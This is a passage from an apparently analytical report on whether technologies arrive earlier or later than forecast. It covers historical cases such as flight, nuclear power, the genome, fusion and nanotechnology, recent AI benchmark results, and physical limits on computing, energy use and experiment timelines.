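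AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. So even if simple inventions are unusually likely to cause jumps, the chance that any one of them will is low. To be persuaded otherwise, AI Impacts would want strong reasons to think that intelligence is exceptionally simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

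The reply is sound, but weaker than when AI Impacts wrote it. AI Impacts called the base rate of jumps "extremely low" when it had verified only about five of more than ten years. By 2020 Grace had concluded that they were more common than she used to think, and 14 percent of progress is not extremely low. Her list also has two cases, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, in which a surprise in basic science led directly to a large jump. But she counts about 70 scientific discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century, including penicillin, and most caused no jump that she knows of. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps either, but the chess data end in 2018 and the image recognition data end in 2012.

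A single insight can cause a jump only if everything else the technology needs already exists and is unused. Potter's waits suggest that this has been uncommon since 1900, but the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, is one example. Its components had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them.

The laser mainly changed how fast the intensity of artificial light increased. AI Impacts found no robust jump in that intensity, and the one possible jump came from explosive flashes in the 1940s, before the laser existed. But the highest intensity had doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945, and after the first laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for over 15 years. Those roughly 30 doublings would have taken 300 years at the old rate. A forecaster who had correctly ruled out a jump in 1960 but expected the old rate to continue would have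 been wrong by more than 280 years by 1975.

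## When have experts been surprised by an early arrival, and when by a late one?

Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reprints what Wilbur Wright said when he accepted a gold medal in Paris in November 1908. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them were flying two years later. He had avoided making any predictions since, he said.

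Early arrivals are easy to collect because people enjoy stories about experts who were too pessimistic. Late arrivals leave fewer anecdotes because a technology's failure to arrive doesn't happen on a particular day. A fair test has to include both kinds of surprise and their causes.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The Wright brothers had just come home from a bad summer in North Carolina. Their new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the opposite way from what Wilbur intended. Retellings of his forecast differ on how long he thought flight would take, though he is pessimistic in all of them. In another account he said that people would fly, but not in his lifetime, and a popular version has him say a thousand years.

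Much of the trouble came from bad data. Engineers calculated lift using an eighteenth-century constant for air pressure that was about 50 percent too high. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested around 200 model wings and replaced the old figures with their own. Their 1902 glider flew well, and the powered machine followed in December 1903.

This was mostly a poor forecast. Wilbur judged how far off flight was while relying on incorrect information, and much of the difficulty went away when he replaced it. Money doesn't explain the Wrights' success, since the astronomer Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department and his aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew. Earlier technology certainly helped, but light enough engines had existed for years, so the aeroplane was if anything late, even though it arrived sooner than Wilbur expected.

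### Rutherford, Szilard and the missing element

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in splitting atoms "was talking moonshine", according to a Times report quoted in Smith (2008), *Utopia on the sidewalk*. Physicists could split atoms by firing protons at them, and a direct hit released more energy than the proton carried. But nearly all the protons missed, so the process as a whole used far more energy than it produced. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times carried the news under the words "A theory exploded" (*Splitting of the Atom*, 1933).

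Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read the Times report in his London hotel and went out for a walk. He later said he was crossing a street when he thought of a way round the problem, although historians dispute the timing. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could release four, then eight. Eighty such doublings would split about a kilogram of uranium.

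Szilard didn't know which element would do this. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had found. He wanted to test all 92 elements one by one and thought £2,000 would pay for it, but the physicists he approached showed little enthusiasm.

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that even then the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and that when a colleague asked what he meant, he said "10 percent". Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. That doesn't show that 10 percent was a bad estimate, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen about one time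 in ten.

Szilard's 1933 concept of a nuclear chain reaction did not include fission, and Fermi's group built about thirty smaller test piles before the one that worked. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* makes the development look smoother than it was by claiming that the concept worked the first time anyone tried it.

Rutherford was right about his own method but should not have extended the verdict to every method. The surprise had two causes. First, progress fed on itself, because physicists found the neutron in 1932 and came across fission by using it as a tool. Second, the war brought enormous sums of money, which allowed physicists to get from fission to a reactor in four years. Szilard's £2,000 might not have brought the date forward by several years, even though uranium was on his list. Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split it without realising, so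 Szilard might well have missed fission too.

No trend would have helped a forecaster predict the arrival of atomic energy, because its useful output was zero in 1933, 1938 and November 1942.

### The human genome, 1 percent done at half-time

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In the autumn of 1997, JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government, found that about 80 million letters, or 2.7 percent, were in public databases in stretches of useful length. Half of these had been added in the previous six months, so the share in May 1997 had been about 1.3 percent.

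Here is what three forecasters could have made of the same numbers in November 1997.

| Method | Date for the whole sequence |
|---|---|
| Average pace since 1990 | about 2250 |
| Pace of the last six months | 2034 |
| Total keeps doubling every six months | mid-2000 |

The centres finished a rough draft covering about 90 percent of the human genome in June 2000. In April 2003 the National Human Genome Research Institute (2003) declared the project complete, with about 99 percent of the gene-containing regions read at 99.99 percent accuracy.

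The third forecaster was partly lucky. Only about 180 million letters were public by September 1998, so the doubling time had stretched to eight or nine months. The project's leaders also decided to produce a "working draft" first, so the project began counting draft sequence, which takes less work than finished sequence. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, recalls in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001) that less than 15 percent was done in February 1999. The databases then reached 1 billion letters in November 1999 and 2 billion four months later.

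Collins based his own forecast on sequencing capacity rather than a trend. Before a meeting in Houston that February, he estimated that the five largest centres could soon make 36 million readings a year. At 500 letters each, with three-quarters usable, that comes to 13.5 billion letters, about 4.5 times the length of the genome. A draft needs four or five times the genome's length because the readings overlap at random. So he proposed covering 90 percent of the genome by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of the previous goal. Some centres would have to expand tenfold within months, although experience suggested that growing more than two- or threefold in a year almost never worked. They had fallen well behind by September but then caught up.

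Increasing returns explain a good part of this. Collins credits the maps, the cheaper methods and the practice on simpler organisms that the project had funded in its early years. It also mattered that the largest centres were about to get a big increase in funding. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* attributes the hurry to competition from Celera, a private company that entered the race in 1998. Collins grants that Celera was an extra incentive but denies that the project had been relaxed before. He was hardly a neutral judge, but the new sequencing machines did come from years of earlier work.

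The Human Genome Project's planners had always meant to build maps and tools first and sequence the genome last, so the case doesn't show that they were badly wrong. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) describes production sequencing as having begun "only recently", once costs had fallen far enough. The official date moved by two years out of fifteen. The early finish should have surprised outsiders who saw that 1 percent was done and assumed progress would continue at the same rate.

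The last part of the genome took much longer to sequence. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, an independent tally, puts the finished share at 92.3 percent in 2006 and notes that the project had declared some complex regions outside its scope. Most of these were long repetitive stretches, and researchers didn't publish a complete sequence until 2022. If the last 8 percent counts, the genome was finished seventeen years late rather than two years early.

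### Fusion power

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting controlled fusion power within two decades. The forecast had some basis, because fission had gone from the first reactor to the first power station in under twelve years, and the hydrogen bomb had just shown that fusion worked. More than seventy years later, no commercial fusion plant is running.

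Fusion researchers made rapid progress for decades. They measure it with the triple product, which multiplies the density of the hot fuel by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. By a common estimate, the best value doubled about every 1.8 years between 1970 and the late 1990s, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. It still fell short because it had started so far below what a power plant needs. That distance mattered as much as the growth rate, which on its own would have led someone to expect success.

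Then the machines became too large to replace quickly. The governments behind ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start it about ten years later. The schedule announced in 2024 has research operations beginning in 2034 and the use of the fuel needed for full power in 2039. When each experiment takes decades, engineers can use the lessons of one to improve the next only a few times in a century, which is too slow to speed up progress.

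In December 2022, for the first time, a laser experiment in California produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered, with 3.15 megajoules out for 2.05 in. That was ten years after the laboratory's target date. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy equaled roughly 1 percent of the electricity used, before losses in converting heat to electricity.

Supporters of fusion blame its delay on a lack of money. In a 1976 plan, the American government projected a demonstration plant around 1990 on the most generous budget, and warned that on the lowest one a practical plant might never be built. Congress never funded the most generous budget. That helps explain why fusion missed 1990, but only in part, because the planners also underestimated how hard it would be to keep the fuel stable. More money would probably have sped up progress, but not enough to deliver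 fusion on time.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that people could build machines out of individual molecules, and popularized the idea in a 1986 book. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes his route. Living cells contain molecular motors, pumps and cables made of protein. Engineers would first learn to design their own proteins, then use protein machines to build a second generation that could work without water, made of tougher materials such as diamond. The enthusiasts J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas separately estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week.

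The first step has largely happened. Biochemists now design new proteins routinely, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for working out how. No one has built the second generation, or a factory that assembles products atom by atom. Chip factories don't qualify, because they still etch and deposit material in bulk.

It isn't clear whether atom-by-atom manufacturing is late because it is hard or because few people tried. The United States set up a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and its early planning documents described building things atom by atom. Once the money arrived, the initiative redefined the field as the control of matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, which included fine powders and coatings. Works in Progress reports a suspicion that the makers of such products rushed to claim the funds. Much of the new money therefore went to other work that was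 also called nanotechnology. Biology is a weaker guide to atom-by-atom manufacturing than enthusiasts suppose. Birds proved that flight was possible, but aeroplanes still had to work on different principles.

### Kurzweil's hundred years in twenty-five

At a nanotechnology conference in 2000, Ray Kurzweil said that the next 20 to 25 years would bring what would be 100 years of progress at the current rate. Reason's *More More More* reports the speech, in which he also said that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. The two claims don't quite match. If the rate doubles every ten years, the total after T years, measured in years of progress at the starting rate, is

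(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

This gives 43 years' worth after 20 years and 67 after 25. Reaching 100 takes 30 years. (His other claim that day, that the twenty-first century would bring 1,000 times as much technical change as the twentieth, does follow from a doubling every decade.)

His deadline passed in 2025, and although overall progress has no unit, some of his more specific forecasts are easy to check.

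- He expected medicine to add more than a year to life expectancy every year within a decade. American life expectancy rose from 76.8 in 2000 to 78.7 in 2010, less than two years in total.
- He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by 2020. He had put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Graphics cards on sale in late 2020 gave about 4 × 10^13 for that money at standard precision, several hundred times too few.
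- He expected glasses and contact lenses to write images straight onto the retina by 2010, which they did not, and fast wireless access everywhere, which was close to right.

Kurzweil cited the genome as evidence, noting that the cost of reading a letter of DNA had fallen from $10 to about a penny in ten years. Sequencing was a good example of a field with increasing returns, but it was a mistake to treat it as typical. Other speakers in the same hall were describing how hard it still was to move molecules around.

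### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Individual cases can't show whether forecasters usually predict dates that are too late, because cases can be chosen to support either answer. Reviews of whole sets of forecasts are better evidence, though some have a built-in bias.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications were, which fits the idea that steady trends make a field easier to predict. However, a list like this can't reveal surprisingly early arrivals, because a failed forecast means the technology came late or never, and technologies that arrived without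 warning aren't on the list.

In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made twenty years earlier. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about half simply false. Kurzweil graded himself much more generously, rating 86 percent of an earlier batch of predictions about 2009 correct, so the score depends a good deal on who does the grading.

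*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared published forecasts with what happened and found that the forecast dates were too late about as often as they were too early. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods such as trend fitting were better at predicting the date.

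That result counts against premise 5 of the argument for early arrival, which holds that forecasters project the past forward and so leave out the speed-up. If this were their main error across technology, most of their predicted dates would be too late. Either many forecasters already allow for acceleration, or they make other errors that offset leaving it out. Premise 5 can still hold in a particular field, as it did for solar power.

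### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

In laboratory experiments, people underestimate exponential growth by a lot. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people the early values of a growing series and asked them to estimate a later one by intuition. In a typical series, 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five steps later is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give answers below a tenth of the correct figure. The error got worse as growth got faster. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

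In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) later found the same habit when they paid a representative sample of Americans for correct answers about compound interest. About a third answered as though interest never compounds.

This makes early surprises more likely, but only when a quantity is growing. It also describes intuition, and forecasters can use a spreadsheet instead. The chip industry, for example, planned around doublings for decades.

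People who forecast their own work tend to make the opposite error and expect to finish too soon. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. They thought about the steps they had planned and not about how earlier projects had gone. Fusion scientists and the builders of ITER were also forecasting their own work, while an outsider who saw in 1997 that 1 percent of the genome had been sequenced was extrapolating from someone else's progress. But insiders can also predict too late a date, as Wilbur Wright did for flight.

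### AI benchmarks have beaten the forecasts

AI is the best current test because forecasters recorded their probabilities in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6 percent on average and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In the same tournament, the forecasters expected too much progress in climate technologies such as cheap hydrogen, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

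Experts' forecasts of AI progress may still be too slow. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI has improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems kept by the research group Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at about 5 percent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before.

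The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across all of FrontierMath. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 58 percent. A model that scored 5 percent would then have solved about 9 percent of the sound problems, so the correction can account for only a small part of the rise.

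ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which is the software that connects the model to the puzzles and manages what it remembers. OpenAI had designed some features of that harness, and only the 62.7 percent score is comparable with the earlier ones. A forecaster who had predicted either score without specifying the harness could claim to have been right.

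A score can leap like this even when the underlying improvement is steady. Suppose a model's odds of solving a puzzle multiply by 2.7 every month. Starting from 0.5 percent, it solves 1.3 percent after one month, 9 percent after three, 21 percent after four and 66 percent after six. The actual scores rose in roughly this way, and the example assumes a constant rate of improvement. So forecasters expected too little, but we can't conclude from these results that AI progress was accelerating.

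### General AI and economic use have been slower

Some forecasts for general AI have moved later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the "first general AI system" was around 2031 in early 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026. The date for "weakly general AI" was about 2026 or 2027 for much of 2023 and 2024, but had moved to August 2028 by July 2026.

Part of this drift means very little. If forecasters give an event the same 10 percent chance every year, their median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves back a year for each year the event doesn't happen. The move from 2031 to late 2032 took about a year and a half, roughly what constant odds would produce. The forecasting question also requires the first general system to assemble a complicated model car as well as pass written tests, so slow progress in robotics can delay the date however well language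 models do at mathematics.

FRI's panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast is 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. But FRI's question requires an AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its forecasts and those on Metaculus are for different events.

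Older AI forecasts also give reason for caution. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. Many of those dates had passed by the time the review came out, so for decades AI, like fusion, was running later than forecasters had expected.

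Economic use has also lagged behind the tests. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. In work that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

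Profits could still follow, since firms may need time to reorganise. But writing code was only one step in getting software to people who want it, and the other steps have not become 180 percent faster. Someone who correctly forecast the benchmark scores of 2026 and assumed that profits would rise with them would have expected those profits too soon.

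## What limits does physics set?

A firm can reorganise to remove some bottlenecks, but it can't remove limits set by the laws of physics. Physics can cap a device's performance or the energy people can use, or set a minimum time for a step. Premise 4 of the argument for early arrival is that progress doesn't level off before the advance comes. A cap counts against this premise only if it is close enough to make progress level off before then. A step with a minimum duration is a bottleneck, which premise 3 rules out.

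### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, meaning that it resets the bit to 0 whatever it held before. Picture a box containing a single gas molecule. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To reset the bit, you slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule must be in the left half. The molecule's pressure is kT/V, where T is the temperature, V the volume and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

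W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

The molecule has the same energy as before, so all this work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. In 2016, experimenters flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, less than 50 percent above the bound.

Even a better-designed device must give off heat when it erases a bit. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that physical laws never take two different starting states to the same final state. If the bit ends as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, some trace of its old value must survive as heat in the motion of surrounding molecules.

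The bound applies only to lost information. A computer can undo NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, so NOT requires no minimum energy, but it can't undo AND, because three of the four possible inputs give the same answer. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only steps it can undo. In principle, then, computing requires no minimum energy. Correcting errors does require some, because the machine has to erase the record of each error.

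### How fast can a kilogram of matter compute?

Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs a time of at least

t = h/(4E)

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

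The proof is short. Quantum mechanics describes how far the new state overlaps with the old one by a sum S of waves, one for each energy the system might have. Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) to each wave and average the results, which gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. Two fully distinguishable states have no overlap, so both parts are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and t can't be less than h/(4E).

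One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes a second between two states, or half as many if the system passes through a long series of different states. Lloyd applies the higher rate to all the energy in one kilogram of matter, mc², and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had reached a similar limit in 1962, 1.36 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but his figure is still about a quarter of Lloyd's.

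Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, because all its matter would have to turn into energy, at around a billion degrees. Even if only one in every 10^10 operations produced an error, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 operations a second.

Lloyd compares these limits with a computer from around 2000 that did 10^10 operations a second. If speed doubled every two years from there, it would take about 200 years to reach the limit for ordinary matter and about 270 to reach the higher one (Lloyd says 250). He thinks the trend is highly unlikely to last that long.

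### How many doublings do chips have left?

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. That is about 700 femtojoules (7 × 10^-13 joules) per operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing this figure directly with Landauer's bound, which applies to each bit erased, because the comparison depends on how many bits an operation erases.

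In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that a very lean circuit would switch at least 30 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers, and that the number of switches rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation would then take 480 switches. If each switch erases one bit at Landauer's minimum, the total is 0.0014 femtojoules, about 500,000 times less than the H100 uses, a gap of 19 doublings in efficiency.

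Other ways of counting give very different answers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI hardware uses about 5 × 10^19 times Landauer's minimum energy for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes. That would leave room for 65 doublings in efficiency. But the minimum used in this estimate is only enough energy to erase about 12 bits, while writing a token takes around a trillion operations. Hardware could achieve all 65 doublings only if nearly all of those operations were reversible.

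Chips of the present kind, known as CMOS, should stop improving much sooner. Ho and colleagues add up the two main uses of energy in an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy of one switch, N the number of switches, L the average length of wire charged for each switch, C the wire's capacitance per unit length, and V the voltage. Q has to be 10 to 100 times Landauer's bound, or heat would flip bits at random. The energy used to charge the wires is harder to reduce. Their capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, and lowering the voltage too far makes transistors leak current.

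Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range, drew values at random and found a typical limit of about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. Their uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the limit could be from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum much higher, at around 100 femtojoules per operation, and says the trend is already flattening. But one of the two sources it cites, the paper by Ho and colleagues, gives a limit that works out at 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. The 100-femtojoule figure seems to describe current designs more than a physical limit.

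The table counts from the H100 and assumes that efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, its pace since 2000.

| Limit | Energy per 16-bit operation | Doublings left | Years from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor in the 2026 paper | 100 femtojoules | 2.8 | 8 |
| CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues | 3.4 | 7.7 | 21 |
| Landauer's bound, 480 erasures | 0.0014 | 19 | 51 |

The dates are rough, because efficiency gains can slow long before chips get near a physical limit. Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000, then grew more slowly. Extending the earlier rate to 2022 would have overestimated chip efficiency by a factor of about 90, even though chips were still far from the limits set by physics.

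The CMOS limit calculated by Ho and colleagues also doesn't cover reversible circuits, optical connections or chips that compute inside their memory. Kurzweil would expect one of these to take over, since he thinks a new technology replaces each one that reaches its limits. That could happen, but a forecaster who relies on it is predicting an invention rather than extending a trend.

Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free, computing would cost an eleventh as much, and any further saving would have to come from efficiency or cheaper power. At constant electricity prices, a 207-fold gain in efficiency would bring the total fall in cost to about 2,300-fold, or 11 doublings of computing per dollar.

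### Waste heat and the temperature of the Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy works out what happens if energy use keeps growing at 2.3 percent a year, close to its long-run average. That is a tenfold rise every century. The Earth warms until it radiates as much as it takes in, so its average temperature in kelvin is

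T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33.

F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share of it that the Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiation. The 33 kelvin is the warming from the natural greenhouse effect. In 2000, waste heat (p) was about 0.11 watts per square metre of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. The equation gives these results.

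| Year | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.1% | 0.07°C |
| 2200 | 1.1% | 0.7°C |
| 2300 | 11% | 7°C |
| 2400 | 114% | 54°C |

The average temperature would reach the boiling point of water around 2427. Murphy says this illustrates how absurd the extrapolation is and is not a prediction. He expects energy use to peak much earlier, possibly within decades.

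The conclusion hardly depends on the details, because the growth is exponential. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay the limit by one century. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that even at 1 percent growth the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their simple model gives 0.36°C of warming for heavily industrialised regions in 2100, slightly less than the figure of about 0.5°C from a detailed climate simulation. Waste heat is currently only 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

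Solar power adds less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect 10 percent of the light, on land that used to reflect 30 percent, add 22 watts of heat for every 100 they absorb. But panels on Earth can't collect more sunlight than the planet receives, and if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, people would need all of that sunlight in about 400 years.

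Estimates of this date depend on how fast energy use was growing when they were made. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, calculated in the 1960s that heat from human activity would rival sunlight in less than two hundred years. That implies growth of about 5 percent a year, and growth has been slower since.

The limit would come far sooner if growth sped up. About 14 doublings of today's energy use would boil the Earth. At 2.3 percent annual growth, that would take over 400 years. If output doubled every one to three weeks, as Hanson guesses it might in the next mode of growth, and energy use kept pace, it would take less than a year.

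### Can value grow without more energy?

Many economists would reply that value doesn't have to come from using more energy. A better medicine or a new theorem can be worth a great deal and require hardly any energy. The world already uses about 1 percent less energy per dollar of output each year, so output has grown about 3 percent a year while energy use has grown 2 percent.

Murphy accepts that this can hold for a while, but he points out that efficiency has limits too. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the most efficient white light possible. Once those gains run out and energy use stops growing, all economic growth has to come from things that need no extra energy. If half the economy depends on physical resources at that point, and total output still rises tenfold a century, that share falls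 to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free, which Murphy thinks is impossible when supply is fixed and everybody needs them.

A shrinking share is less absurd than he suggests. Farming once made up most of the US economy and now makes up about 1 percent, though food is still essential. But the food supply grew enormously over that time. If it had been fixed, people would have bid up the price of food as they grew richer. How far economic value can grow with a fixed energy supply therefore depends on how readily people accept other things in place of physical goods. If those other things are poor substitutes, total output levels off, as in the earlier example of cheap computing.

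I think that Murphy is probably right about growth over several centuries, but that his argument matters very little for when any particular invention arrives. Even under his extreme assumptions, waste heat would warm the Earth by less than a tenth of a degree this century.

### Electricity for data centres

Electricity supply is a much nearer limit. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. At that growth rate, nearly 15 percent a year, data centres would by the mid-2050s need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024.

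More efficient chips may not reduce the total power AI uses. *Photons = Tokens* argues that when AI gets ten times cheaper to run, people find more than ten times as many uses for it, such as processing documents in bulk or translating speech as it happens. If so, total power use keeps rising even as each operation uses less.

This limit comes from how fast companies can build power stations, lines and transformers. Physics doesn't set it, since 415 terawatt-hours is only about 0.3 percent of all the energy people use. Money and better planning can raise the limit, but it can still delay an AI system by years if computing power is the bottleneck for AI research.

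### Steps that take a minimum time

A drug trial shows what more knowledge can and can't speed up. Suppose researchers need to see 300 heart attacks to tell whether a drug prevents them, and 3 percent of patients have one each year. Then they need 10,000 patient-years, which could be 2,000 patients for five years or 10,000 patients for one. More money can shorten the trial by paying for more patients. But if the drug takes three years to have any effect, a one-year trial won't detect it, however many patients enroll.

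Moderna and American government scientists designed their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised it in December. Volunteers in the main trial got two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so no volunteer could provide evidence until six weeks after the first dose. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days out of eleven months.

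Researchers can sometimes replace a slow step with a faster one. In early trials of HIV drugs, they waited for patients to fall ill or die. Once they had shown that the amount of virus in the blood predicts illness, they could measure the virus instead and get an answer within months. But they needed long trials to establish that link.

Experiments that depend on earlier results are also hard to speed up. Suppose a project needs five experiments, each lasting a year, and each result determines what to try next. If every experiment has two possible results, a rich laboratory could finish in one year by running all 31 experiments that might be needed at the same time. With ten possible results per experiment, it would have to run 11,111.

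Construction usually takes far longer than the physical minimum. Engineers normally judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and builders put up the Empire State Building in about 410 days. When a power station takes ten years, most of the delay comes from permits, financing and supply, which people could in principle shorten.

Signals can't travel faster than light, which limits how large a fast computer can be. Light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100 chip. A signal from New York to London takes at least 19 thousandths of a second, or about 34 million cycles. Distant machines can work on separate parts of a problem, but they lose a lot of time if each step needs an answer from the other machine. For research that takes months, a delay this short makes no difference.

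Suppose a project is forecast to take ten years, with seven spent thinking and building and three spent waiting for experiments. The waiting means the project can't take less than three years, however fast the rest becomes. But if the thinking and building become ten times faster, the project will take 3.7 years and finish more than six years earlier than forecast.

### How near does a ceiling have to be?

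The worked example with φ = 1.5 from the start of the report can show when a ceiling delays an arrival. Suppose growth slows as knowledge A approaches a ceiling K:

dA/dt = 0.02 × A^1.5 × (1 − A/K).

As before, a forecaster at year 20 fits a constant growth rate to the data so far and predicts when knowledge will reach level 4.

| Ceiling | Forecast | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 62 | Year 50 |
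| 1,000 | Year 62 | Year 50 |
| 10 | Year 72 | Year 63 |
| 5 | Year 84 | Year 93 |

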